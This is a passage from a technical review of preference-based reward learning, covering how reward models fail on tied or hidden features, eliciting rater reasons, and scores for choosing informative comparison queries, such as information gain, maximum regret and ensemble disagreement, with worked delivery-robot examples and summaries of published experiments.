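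- **Noise.** The researchers tried a rater with Bradley-Terry noise, a rater who gave more weight to the end of a clip, one who skipped pairs where both options were poor, and one who gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. Test accuracy stayed high while the agents got much worse. Some reward models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy produced worse agents than others with 98.5 per cent.
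- **Partial observability.** The simulated rater cared about where the food went, but the reward model could not see the food. The feeding success rate fell from 97 per cent to 4 per cent, with the agent bringing the spoon to the mouth and spilling its contents. An agent trained on the true reward, with the same restricted view, succeeded 99 per cent of the time, so the missing information hurt the reward model rather than the agent.

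Better coverage would not have fixed every failure. The scratching task still failed with more data, a larger network, no distractors, no noise and full information. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers gave the reward model an input that recorded whether a scratch had happened. The network seems to have had trouble learning to detect scratches from positions and forces, which is a different problem from tied features. A simulated running task caused much less trouble. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, and 7,140 comparisons were enough for the reward model to score the good agent about as highly as the agent trained on it.

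Collecting new comparisons from the agent as it learns may not be enough to fix the problem, even though a spinning arm would soon turn up in the pool. Tien and colleagues added ten trajectories from the latest agent in each of 50 rounds, and the problem persisted. They describe the test as preliminary, and they labelled every new pair instead of choosing informative ones, so it doesn't rule out the methods in later sections.

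### Asking raters for their reasons

Designers can also learn more from an existing pair by asking the rater to explain the choice. In the delivery town, a user who chooses the park and adds "the grass doesn't bother me" gives the robot information about grass alone, which it could not get from any choice in that pool. This explanation has the same effect as adding the row (0, 1, 0) to the matrix.

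Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, apply this to neural reward models. In their example, a robot should pick up whichever box is large enough to store toys, but in every comparison the large box is red and the small one blue. A reward model can get every answer right by looking at colour. Their method, ReCouPLe, collects a short reason with each choice, such as "the cube is larger", and works as follows:

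1. A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, which defines a direction in the same space where the reward model represents trajectories.
2. The method splits the representation of each trajectory into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it.
3. Training pushes the reward model to explain the choice using the first part. A strict version also requires the second part to contribute equally to the scores of both trajectories. A looser version only asks it to matter less than the first.

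Hwang and colleagues tested it on simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. They trained on two tasks at a time, with the larger cube red in one and blue in the other, and then swapped the colours for testing. On the picking task, an ordinary reward model predicted 60 per cent of the colour-swapped comparisons correctly, and the strict version of ReCouPLe predicted 82 per cent. With camera images as input, the figures were 17 and 71 per cent. Because 17 per cent is far below chance, the ordinary model was mostly following colour. When they trained on four tasks without images, however, the strict version did slightly worse than the ordinary model on pulling, at 86 per cent against 91.

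Giving reasons takes time, but most comparisons can do without them. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy on the colour-swapped picking task was still 78 per cent. More comparisons helped mainly when they came with reasons. Increasing the number per task from 1,000 to 2,000 raised ReCouPLe's accuracy to 91 per cent but barely improved the ordinary model's.

The experiments don't show whether a reason alone can help a reward model separate two features that always occur together. The word "larger" helps only if the model connects it with size, and in a pool where the larger cube is always red, the model could just as well connect the word with redness. In every colour-swap test, the training tasks had opposite colour patterns, so only size could explain the shared reason in all of them. The ordinary model gained little from the same mixture, which suggests that the reasons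 helped the model trained with them use variation already in the data. Reasons may help less in a pool without that variation. The reasons were also generated by a program that knew the true reward. A human rater may give a vague or incomplete reason, or may not know why they preferred one clip to the other.

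## Scoring how informative a comparison will be

Even when the pairs in a pool can be used to identify every weight, many of them would waste a rater's time. A system therefore computes a selection score for each candidate pair and shows the rater the pair with the highest score. Planning the best whole sequence of questions is NP-hard, so the usual methods plan only one question ahead.

Most of the scores start from the same two quantities. For a pair of trajectories A and B, the first is p(w), the probability that a rater with weights w picks A. The second is p̄, the system's forecast of the answer, which is the average of p(w) over the system's belief about w.

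### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues chose their queries by volume removal. The belief is like a heap of sand with a total volume of 1, spread over the possible weights and highest where they are most probable. When the rater picks A, Bayes' rule multiplies the height of the heap at each w by p(w), then scales the whole heap back up to a volume of 1. The volume removed is the amount lost before the rescaling. It is 1 − p̄ if the rater picks A and p̄ if the rater picks B. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, give the score as the smaller of these amounts, so that even the less helpful answer removes as much as possible:

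min(1 − p̄, p̄)

Later papers take the average over the two answers instead. The rater picks A with probability p̄, so the expected volume removed is

p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

Both versions of the score are largest when p̄ is one half. Computing them takes only a sample of weight vectors from the belief and a formula for the rater's choices. Picking the query with the highest score would be a good way to choose if raters never made mistakes. Each answer would then rule out every weight vector on one side of a plane, and the best query would eliminate half of the belief's probability whatever the answer.

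With noisy raters, the score has a serious flaw. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that showing the rater the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score. The proof is short:

1. For a query with K options, let P̄(q) be the forecast probability that the rater picks option q. The expected volume removed is 1 minus the sum of the squares of these probabilities.
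2. The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they all equal 1/K. It is then also 1/K, and no query can score more than 1 − 1/K.
3. If all the options are the same trajectory, every possible rater picks each one with probability 1/K. The query therefore reaches the limit, which for two options is one half.

(The printed proof squares the probabilities before averaging them over the belief, whereas the score needs the average first. The limit is the same either way.)

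If a rater is equally likely to choose either option whatever their reward function, the answer halves the probability density everywhere. This counts as removing half the volume, but rescaling then restores the original distribution.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the search, since an optimiser over continuous trajectories tends to stop at a local maximum, which may be a better question than the global maximum. The proof also requires the probabilities of the two answers to add up to 1. Bıyık and Sadigh sped up their sampling by replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with min(1, exp(±w·ψ)), which does not meet this requirement. If the score also used that approximation, identical trajectories would score zero.

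*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) also points out that nearly identical trajectories cause the same trouble. Suppose a household robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be the user's favourite. Volume removal favours comparing 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second because an errorless answer would rule out half the possible speeds, but no real user could tell the two motions apart.

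### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing queries by information gain instead. This is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief, where entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a 95/5 chance has 0.29 bits, and a certainty has none.

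Working out the new belief after each possible answer to each candidate query would be slow. There is a shortcut, because an answer reveals exactly as much about the weights as the weights would reveal about the answer:

information gain = h(p̄) − average of h(p(w)) over the belief

The term h(p̄) is the learner's uncertainty about what the rater will say. The average after it is the rater's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable the answer would still be if the learner knew the weights. A good question is one the rater can answer confidently but the learner can't predict.

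The two users of the delivery robot have weights (−1, −2, −5) and (−1, −5, −2) on length, grass and asphalt. Suppose the robot considers them equally likely. In one query, the first route is 700 metres longer than the second but has 100 metres less grass and 100 metres less asphalt. The reward gap is −0.7 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0 for the first user and −0.7 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0 for the second. Both users would answer at random, so the learner and the rater each have 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, and the information gain is zero.

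In another query the routes are equally long, but one has 0.98 km of grass and the other 0.98 km of asphalt. The gap is 2.94 for the asphalt-averse user, who chooses the grass route 95 per cent of the time, and −2.94 for the grass-averse user, who chooses it 5 per cent of the time. The learner's uncertainty is still 1 bit, but the rater's is 0.29, which leaves a gain of 0.71 bits. The change in the learner's belief gives the same figure, because either answer moves the belief from 50/50 to 95/5 and lowers its entropy from 1 bit to 0.29.

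Volume removal gives both queries a score of one half. The table adds three pairs from the earlier examples.

| Pair | Asphalt-averse user picks the first | Grass-averse user picks the first | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both users indifferent | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Grass against asphalt, equal length | 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Park route A against road B | 75% | 21% | 0.50 | 0.22 |
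| Paved routes of 1.5 and 1.2 km | 43% | 43% | 0.49 | 0 |
| Paved detour C against road B | 80% | 55% | 0.44 | 0.05 |

Volume removal even puts the two paved routes, which cannot separate these users at all, above the comparison of C with B, which can.

When estimated from a sample of weight vectors, information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal. But it depends more on the model of the rater, which it uses to estimate the rater's uncertainty. If the model overstates how decisive raters are, the score will be too high for questions they can't answer.

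Choosing the query with the highest information gain each time also isn't guaranteed to come close to the best possible sequence of queries. Bıyık and colleagues argued in 2019 that it would, but the journal version of the work, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), says that there is no such guarantee. The 2019 proof relied on submodularity, which means that each query added to a fixed list contributes less as the list grows. When a system chooses queries based on earlier answers, this must hold after every possible answer. It doesn't, because a surprising answer can leave the learner less certain and make a later question more valuable. Volume removal does have a guarantee, but it only covers the volume removed, and a query can remove a lot of volume even if the rater answers at random.

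### Simulations and user studies

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a car on a road with another vehicle, a machine that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past an obstacle. For each task they generated 500,000 random pairs of trajectories and used each score to choose which pairs to show. They drew 100 random sets of true weights, simulated a rater for each, and measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched the true one. Choosing pairs by information gain led to faster learning on all four tasks. The simulated raters also made fewer mistakes on these pairs, especially early on, though their error rate was only slightly lower than on randomly chosen pairs.

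The simulated raters followed the same choice formula that the scores assumed, which favours a score that makes full use of that formula. The user studies are therefore stronger evidence. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing studies, and 12 in the study with a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 selected using each score. The questions came in random order, and participants didn't know which score had been used to select each one.

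- Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks, rating them on a seven-point scale (p < 0.005).
- They said less often that they could not tell the two options apart. The difference was statistically significant for driving and tossing, but not for the Fetch robot.
- At the end of the driving and tossing studies, each participant saw one trajectory optimised for the weights learned with each score. They significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

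These studies were small, and participants first ranked the features by importance, which was meant to keep their answers consistent. The studies also compared information gain only with volume removal, so they do not show how much it improves on random questions when real people answer.

### Letting the rater answer "About Equal"

A rater who can't tell two trajectories apart has to guess if the interface demands a choice. Bıyık and colleagues tested a third answer, "About Equal", using a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a threshold δ for the smallest difference a rater notices. If g is the reward gap R(A) − R(B), the probabilities are

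P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − g))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + g))

P(About Equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

With δ = 0, this is the ordinary formula. With δ = 1, the value in most of the experiments, a rater facing an exact tie says "About Equal" 46 per cent of the time and picks each option 27 per cent of the time. At a gap of 3, the rater picks the better option 88 per cent of the time, says "About Equal" 10 per cent and picks the worse option 2 per cent.

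With the extra answer, identical trajectories no longer get the top score for volume removal, because the three answers are not equally likely. They still come close, scoring 0.64 out of a possible 0.67. In the simulations, the extra answer helped volume removal a great deal, but information gain performed better with or without it.

Part of the benefit of the "About Equal" option came from avoiding wrong guesses. To test whether the "About Equal" responses were themselves informative, the researchers reran the simulations without them. Learning was slower on the driving, tossing and Fetch tasks and hardly changed on the linear system. An "About Equal" response indicates that the true weights lie near the query's plane, rather than on one side of it. The option also helped when simulated raters had different thresholds, between 0 and 2, that the learner had to estimate along with the weights.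 The user studies did not include the option, so this evidence comes entirely from simulated raters.

### Predictive entropy and ensemble disagreement

Both volume removal and information gain need a belief over reward functions, which is hard to maintain for a large neural network. Predictive entropy needs only a forecast of the answer:

predictive entropy = h(p̄)

This score is information gain without subtracting the rater's uncertainty. For queries with two options, it ranks pairs in the same order as volume removal, because both scores depend only on how close p̄ is to one half, so it has the same flaw. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) describes the usual version for language models, in which p̄ is the prediction of a single reward model. The score is then highest for the pairs to which the model gives the most similar rewards. Computing it takes only one forward pass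 through one model, but a prediction of 50 per cent may mean either that the model has not yet learned what the rater wants or that the rater has no preference.

Accounting for the rater's uncertainty matters less when raters seldom err. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, studied comparative judgement, in which teachers rank essays by comparing them two at a time. In simulations with low to moderate noise, choosing pairs by entropy recovered the ranking best. At the highest noise levels, it worked better to choose the pair whose answer would most increase the spread of the estimated abilities relative to their uncertainty. This fits the formula for information gain, because with little noise the rater's uncertainty is small for most pairs, so leaving it out changes few choices.

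Ensemble disagreement brings back some of what predictive entropy leaves out. If pₖ is the probability that the kth of K reward models gives to the rater picking A, the score is the variance of these predictions:

ensemble disagreement = (1/K) · Σₖ (pₖ − p̄)²

Christiano and colleagues chose clips in 2017 by the variance across an ensemble's predictions. Every model predicts 50 per cent for a pair of identical trajectories, so the variance is zero and the pair gets the lowest score instead of the highest. Treating the two users of the delivery robot as an ensemble of two gives scores of 0.20 for grass against asphalt, 0.07 for A against B, and 0.02 for C against B. Information gain ranks the three comparisons in the same order.

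Ranking pairs by information gain can give a different order from ranking them by ensemble disagreement, measured as the variance of the models' predictions. When the predictions are close together, information gain in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits) is roughly the variance divided by 2p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the mean prediction. The same variance gives about five times as much information when p̄ is 95 per cent as when it is 50 per cent, so ensemble disagreement undervalues pairs on which the models mostly expect the same answer.

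A greater danger is that the models agree because they have all made the same mistake. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, for instance, every network in an ensemble might learn to reward forward movement. They would then all confidently prefer a spoon that went past the mouth, and the comparison that could correct them would get a low disagreement score. Separately trained networks can still make the same mistakes because they usually share data and architecture.

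### Why both easy questions and near-ties can be best

Information gain favours questions that raters find easy. Yet a standard result in statistics seems to recommend hard ones. Shen and colleagues derive it from the Fisher information, which measures how much an answer is expected to sharpen an estimate of the weights. For a Bradley-Terry comparison it is

p(1 − p) · ψψᵀ

where p is the probability of picking A under the true weights. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the rater is equally likely to pick either option. Shen and colleagues compare this to chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player. The factor ψψᵀ is a matrix that grows with the differences between the trajectories' features.

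Information gain leads to the same recommendation once the belief is narrow. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the belief, which describes how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties are correlated. Let p be the choice probability at the centre of the belief.

1. The reward gap is w·ψ, so its variance under the belief is ψᵀΣψ.
2. A small change in the gap changes the choice probability by p(1 − p) times as much. The variance of that probability is therefore about [p(1 − p)]² · ψᵀΣψ.
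3. Dividing by 2p(1 − p), as in the link between variance and information gain above, gives

information gain ≈ ½ · p(1 − p) · ψᵀΣψ (in nats)

The most informative pairs are close in total reward but far apart in their features. Suppose the delivery robot has nearly finished learning, and estimates the weights as (−1, −2, −5) with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each. If two routes have equal length, but one has 2.5 km more grass and the other has 1 km more asphalt, their rewards are equal, because 2.5 × 2 = 1 × 5, and the formula gives a gain of 0.013 bits. If the differences are ten times smaller, at 250 metres of grass and 100 metres of asphalt, the rewards are still equal but the gain is a hundred times smaller. Now suppose one route has 1 km more grass and the other has 2.5 km more asphalt. The features are as far apart as in the first pair, but the rewards differ by 10.5, so the rater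 is almost certain to prefer the first route and the gain is about a millionth of a bit.

The conflict disappears once we separate the learner's uncertainty from the rater's. Early on, the learner's belief includes users who want very different things, and a question can divide them evenly. The learner then cannot predict the answer, even though each possible user would find the question easy. The comparison of 0.98 km of grass with 0.98 km of asphalt is an example. Later, all the users still in the running want nearly the same thing, so if the learner cannot predict the answer, the rater would be unsure too. The useful questions are therefore harder, and they yield much less information, at 0.013 bits in the example compared with 0.71 earlier.

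*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) reports simulations in which questions get harder in this way. On the driving task, the first question chosen by information gain was very easy for the simulated rater. By the third, the median probability of a correct answer had dropped to 0.9, and the probability varied much more between runs.

Even when the belief is narrow, an exact tie isn't always the best question. Sometimes the only option is to stretch or shrink a given trade-off, for example by making both routes longer in proportion. Stretching increases ψᵀΣψ but also widens the gap, unless the gap is exactly zero. The product of the two factors is largest at a gap of 2.4, where the rater picks the better route 92 per cent of the time. An easy question can therefore be the best one available if it involves large enough differences.

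### What the near-tie argument assumes about noise

Under Bradley-Terry, only the difference in total value affects how often the rater errs, so comparing 2.5 km of grass with 1 km of asphalt is no harder than comparing 250 metres of grass with 100 metres of asphalt. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) proposes a different rule for choices between options with several attributes, between lotteries, and between payments at different times. Under this rule, the ease of a comparison depends on the difference in value divided by a measure of how dissimilar the options are. Comparisons are harder when they involve larger trade-offs, and easiest when one option is at least as good in every respect.

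This would remove much of the advantage of pairs that are far apart. In the simplest case, the log-odds of the rater's choice equal the reward gap divided by the distance between the features. Multiplying every feature difference by ten then multiplies both the reward gap and the distance by ten, so the log-odds do not change. The large and small near-ties in the example would then be equally informative, instead of differing by a factor of a hundred.

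In part of their method, Wilde and colleagues use a fixed error rate, assuming that a rater picks the better path 85 per cent of the time however close the two are. The rater's uncertainty is then 0.61 bits for every query except exact ties. Subtracting a constant does not affect the ranking, so information gain picks the same pairs as volume removal, and a comparison of 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second scores as high as any other.

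Raters may also split evenly on a pair because they missed a difference between the options. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. The Bradley-Terry model treats both as small reward gaps. When attention is low, the information in an answer is proportional to the square of the rater's attention, so a rater who is half as attentive must answer about four times as many questions to provide the same information. A score that favors near-ties may therefore select many pairs whose answers look random because raters didn't notice the difference. Better pair selection cannot make up for this unless it also changes what raters notice.

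Uneven attention can make the learned ranking depend on which pairs the system asks about. In an example from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters pick A over B and A over C about 60 per cent of the time, but B over C about 88 per cent of the time, because that difference is easier to see. The majority is right on every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A, because B beats C by a wide margin and loses to A by a narrow one. If the system had asked only about A against B and A against C, the model would have ranked A first.

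### Asking only about differences that change behaviour

Information gain measures how much an answer teaches us about the weights, whether or not that affects what the robot does. Suppose the delivery robot has to choose between routes A, B and C. Comparing A with B has the highest information gain, 0.22 bits. But both users like the paved detour C best, so the robot should take C whatever the answer.

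Wilde and colleagues score a query by how costly a mistake it could prevent. Treat negative rewards as costs. For any two weight vectors w₁ and w₂, a planner finds the cheapest path under each, P₁ and P₂. The regret of P₁ under w₂ is the cost of P₁ to a user with weights w₂, divided by the lowest cost that user could have. The score adds the regret in both directions and multiplies by the probability of each weight vector:

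P(w₁) · P(w₂) · [regret of P₁ under w₂ + regret of P₂ under w₁]

The system finds the two weight vectors that maximise this and shows the rater routes P₁ and P₂. If C is closed, the asphalt-averse user's best route is A and the grass-averse user's is B. If each user were given the other's route, its cost would be 2.9/1.8 = 1.6 times the minimum for the first user and 3.0/1.7 = 1.8 times for the second, so the comparison is worth showing. If C is open, P₁ and P₂ are both C, so each ratio is 1, the lowest possible value.

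Wilde and colleagues compared this score with information gain in 200 simulations on each of three tasks, with ten questions per simulation. They measured the error in the weights and how much worse the robot's final path was than the best one.

- **Driving with four features.** Information gain learned the weights more accurately, but the paths were about equally good.
- **Driving with extra features.** Information gain made little progress on the path after the sixth question. With maximum regret, three quarters of the runs were very close to the best path by the eighth.
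- **A mobile robot with 19 weights.** Maximum regret found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions. With information gain, the average path still cost about 15 per cent more than the best after eight. Neither method learned the weights well.

Maximum regret also produced easier questions, though it isn't designed to. On the simpler driving task, the simulated rater's average chance of answering correctly was 0.94 with maximum regret and 0.84 with information gain. Each path in a maximum regret query is the best for some plausible user, so users tend to have a clear favourite. No human raters took part in these tests.

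The method needs a planner that can find the best path for any weights, which may mean training a new policy for each weight vector in a complex task. For the driving tasks, Wilde and colleagues planned paths for 200 weight vectors in advance and chose from the resulting 40,000 pairs. The score also measures only mistakes in the current task. On the simpler driving task, a reward function that gave good paths in training usually gave good ones when the other car started elsewhere. The correlation was 0.92, compared with 0.28 for the error in the weights. For the mobile robot, whose features recorded visits to particular areas, neither the error in the training paths nor the error in the weights predicted how well the robot would do on a new journey.

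Related scores are also designed to find good behaviour rather than exact weights. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh), a software library that implements many of these methods, includes a score by Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019) that finds two likely weight vectors that disagree strongly and shows the best trajectory for each. It also includes Thompson sampling, which draws reward functions at random from the belief and shows the best trajectories under them.

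Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, generalise the idea and drop the need for a planner. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that says how well two reward functions agree about whatever matters in use. The system then prefers queries after which the remaining reward functions should agree as much as possible:

score = Σ over answers q of E[P(q | w) · P(q | w′) · f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)]

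Here E is an average over weight vectors drawn from the current belief, with w and w′ drawn independently. The system uses the same sample for every candidate query, so it doesn't need to compute a new belief for each possible answer.

For the delivery robot, f could be 0 when two users have the same best route and −1 when they don't. With C closed and the two users equally likely, two draws from the belief disagree half the time, so a query that both users answer at random scores −0.5. After the 95/5 question, two draws disagree 9.5 per cent of the time, so that question scores −0.095. With C open, every query scores 0 and none is useful. A different choice of f turns the formula into ordinary information gain.

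Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f. The first checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers to a set of comparisons. The second uses EPIC distance, which is unaffected by differences in scale and potential shaping. The third compares how strongly the two reward functions favour each trajectory in a list. The comparisons or trajectories should come from the setting where the robot will work, which may differ from the setting where raters answer questions.

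They tested this on three transfers from one setting to another, with simulated raters who gave the answer with the higher reward about 95 per cent of the time:

- In an artificial problem with 15 features, ten of the features had a different distribution in the new setting.
- In a feeding task, the questions showed one model of robot arm and the reward had to work for another.
- In a text task, the questions compared comments from a veterinary forum on Reddit, and the reward had to judge comments from a philosophy forum. It combined measurements such as readability and sentiment.

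The scores aimed at the new setting beat information gain on all three, by up to 85 per cent. In the text task, however, the version based on predicted answers ended up ahead even on the measure that the trajectory-list version was designed to improve. Ellis and colleagues suggest that looking only one question ahead may explain this. The experiments did not include maximum regret, so they do not show which of the two approaches is better when a planner is available.

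The designer has to know in advance which behaviour will matter. If the sample of routes for the new town contains no grass, f will treat all grass penalties as equivalent, and the system will have no reason to ask about them. A system that chose questions by information gain would still ask about them, but those questions would be wasted unless the robot encountered grass.

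## Selecting comparisons from a fixed set of trajectories

A selection score can only rank the pairs in the candidate pool. The simplest way to fill that pool is to collect trajectories once, before the rater answers anything, and choose every query from them. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, describe a version that needs no access to the environment:

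1. Take a store of recorded trajectories and cut it into segments.
2. Pair up segments at random.
3. Ask the rater about a few of the pairs, and train several reward models on the answers.
4. Score the other pairs, show the rater the one with the highest score, and retrain the reward models. Repeat until the budget of questions runs out.
5. Use the reward models to put a reward on every recorded step, then train an agent on the recordings. Training an agent this way, without letting it act, is known as offline reinforcement learning.

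The search in step 4 is quick because each reward model scores each trajectory only once, and comparing two trajectories is then a subtraction. With seven reward models and 1,000 trajectories, 7,000 evaluations cover all 499,500 pairs. The rater watches a replay, so there is no need to build a simulator or wait for one to produce the next clip.

Recordings are also useful where experimenting is dangerous. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of intensive care, where a wrong dose can kill. Clinicians can compare the courses of treatment that past patients received, so no one has to test a new one.

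The agent can even learn behaviour that no recording contains. Shin and colleagues used recordings of a simulated robot moving between random points in an open maze. A person compared short segments and preferred those in which the robot moved anticlockwise. The trained agent circled the maze continuously, although no recording showed a complete lap.

### Why random trajectories make weak questions

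Suppose the delivery robot travels along a 1 km street with grass on one side and asphalt on the other. At regular intervals it picks a side at random. The rater is equally likely to be either of the two users from earlier, with weights (−1, −2, −5) and (−1, −5, −2) on length, grass and asphalt. All routes are equally long, so replacing asphalt with grass adds 3 points per kilometre for the first user and subtracts 3 for the second.

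The best feasible comparison, between a route entirely on grass and one entirely on asphalt, has an information gain of 0.72 bits. The table shows the best comparison typically available in a pool of 1,000 random routes.

| Decisions along the street | Chance that a random route is all grass | Largest difference in grass between two routes | Best information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.92 km | 0.68 |
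| 100 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 0.32 km | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10³⁰¹ | 0.10 km | 0.017 |

With more decisions, the random choices average out and every route ends up about half on grass. The best information gain rises only slowly as the pool grows. With 100 decisions, a million random routes would raise it to about 0.3 bits. Adding two planned routes, one for each side of the street, would raise it to 0.72 bits regardless of the number of decisions.

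If the street also gets longer, the differences between random routes grow in kilometres. However, the largest of these differences grows only with the square root of the number of decisions, while the largest feasible difference grows in proportion to that number.

### Building the pool

Random actions can produce good enough data for preference learning when they reach every situation that matters. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random runs of CartPole, a simulated cart with a hinged pole, and let the pole swing all the way round. An agent trained on these recordings and a set of preferences learned to keep the pole upright for 111 of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the random runs. With other preferences, it learned to spin the pole clockwise or anticlockwise.

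Most tasks need some competent behaviour in the pool too. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) provides 30 datasets with preferences from paid crowdworkers. For three driving tasks, it uses 800 trajectories from a driver that succeeded 40 to 80 per cent of the time and 200 from one that succeeded at least 95 per cent. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder mixture for robot-arm tasks, with 50 noisy runs of a working program and 950 runs in which 80 per cent of the actions were random.

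A pool containing only expert demonstrations provides good behaviour but few mistakes to compare it with. It is also a poor test of a selection method, because many offline training algorithms largely copy the recorded actions, so an agent can score well even with an uninformative reward. Shin and colleagues trained agents on expert recordings of a simulated one-legged robot. The agent scored 572 with the true reward and 617 with a constant reward. In a small maze, where the recorded trajectories led to random destinations, replacing the true reward with a constant reduced the score from 104 to 57.

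**How many pairs to score.** Shin and colleagues point out that the system can score random pairs until time runs out and use the best one found, rather than scoring every pair. A draw of 300 pairs has a 95 per cent chance of including one from the top 1 per cent, but that pair may still be much less informative than the best. In the street with 100 decisions, a pair at the edge of the top 1 per cent has an information gain of 0.05 bits, a third of the gain from the best pair in the pool.

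**Matching starting states.** A rater who judges by regret, the shortfall from the best available behaviour, might prefer a well-chosen 3 km trip to a distant customer over a clumsy 1 km trip to a nearby one. A standard reward model would treat this as a preference for long trips. If both routes have the same start and destination, the best available route is the same for both, so judging by regret and judging by total reward give the same answer. But recordings may contain few such pairs. Shin and colleagues pair segments at random, which gives far more comparisons and can teach the reward model that some places are better than others.

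With a linear reward, two pairwise queries are duplicates if their feature differences are the same or exactly opposite, as with A against B and B against A. Near-duplicates do the most harm when a system picks several queries at once. To avoid them, the APReL library by Bıyık and colleagues can group the high-scoring queries into clusters and keep the most central one in each. It can also find the two most similar queries, drop the one with the lower score, and repeat. Designers could thin a whole pool in the same way, but before raters give their first answers, there are no useful scores, so designers must rely on similarity alone.

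### Whether selection beats random pairs

Shin and colleagues compared choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement with choosing them at random on five tasks, using a simulated rater. They scaled the scores so that an agent trained on the true reward gets 100 and one that acts at random gets 0. Ensemble disagreement scored higher on four tasks, including the small maze (94 versus 78), but lower on a traffic-merging task (89 versus 110). These results were averages of only three runs, and they depended on how the agent was trained. With a different offline algorithm, ensemble disagreement scored 55 in the small maze and random pairs scored 87.

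Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot study with six people, who each labelled 100 random pairs from a larger maze. Training on 15 pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement from one person's 100 gave an average score of 117, compared with 120 for 15 random pairs. When they pooled all 600 labelled pairs, the two methods tied. They suggest that selection helps only when there are many more pairs to choose from.

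Yuan and colleagues tested three ways of choosing queries with crowdworkers as raters. Each method got 100 labels. Ensemble disagreement and predictive entropy started with 20 random pairs and then selected 40 more in each of two rounds. One dataset came from a four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze) and the other from the one-legged robot (Hopper). The table gives the agents' average scores over three runs, with standard deviations, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

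| Dataset | Random | Ensemble disagreement | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 46.95 ± 11.91 | 64.43 ± 6.57 | 62.69 ± 7.51 |
| Hopper | 42.75 ± 5.27 | 63.28 ± 8.58 | 44.53 ± 6.83 |

The AntMaze row may contain an error. Yuan and colleagues say they trained all these agents with the IQL algorithm. However, the random-pair result, including its standard deviation, is identical to one they report elsewhere for a different algorithm, CQL, while the entropy result matches one for IQL. The apparent advantage of selection on AntMaze could therefore come from the difference in training algorithm.

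The Hopper results do not have this problem. Ensemble disagreement gained about 20 points there, while predictive entropy did little better than random pairs. We would expect this if the raters found many of the high-entropy pairs hard to judge, but three runs on one dataset are not much evidence.

The theory doesn't guarantee a large gain either. Pace and colleagues prove a bound on the error that remains after a given number of answers about recorded trajectories. Choosing the pairs on which plausible reward functions disagree most multiplies part of this bound by a factor of at most 1, so selection never worsens the bound but may not improve it.

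Yang and colleagues argue that ensemble disagreement wastes questions on behaviour that the agent should avoid anyway. Suppose two actions both lead to a dead end and their immediate rewards are very uncertain. The reward models will disagree about which is better, but a good agent would take neither. Their method, OPRIDE, therefore trains a value function for each reward model, which estimates the total future reward from each situation. If V₁ and V₂ are two of these value functions, it picks the trajectories A and B that maximise

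|[V₁(A) − V₂(A)] − [V₁(B) − V₂(B)]|

This is large when the value functions disagree about how much better one trajectory is than the other. The method has a similar aim to maximum regret but doesn't need a planner.

In a test on seven robot-arm tasks with ten queries each, the average score was 58 with random pairs, 57 with ensemble disagreement and 83 with OPRIDE's selection. All the agents were trained on the learned reward in the same way, so the difference is due to the queries. Most of the improvement was on two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, where the other methods scored below 30 and OPRIDE scored 79.

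Some of the other tasks barely need a learned reward. On a pushing task, OPRIDE scored 59, but an agent trained with a reward of zero everywhere scored 58. OPRIDE also has to update its value functions after every answer, which loses some of the speed gained by searching a fixed pool.

*CLARIFY* (2025) prioritises pairs of segments that raters can easily tell apart. It learns a representation that places such segments far apart and ambiguous ones close together, then favours pairs that are far apart. This should reduce wasted answers, but a strong preference for clear pairs could exclude the near-ties that are useful late in learning.

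### When the recordings suggest the wrong goal

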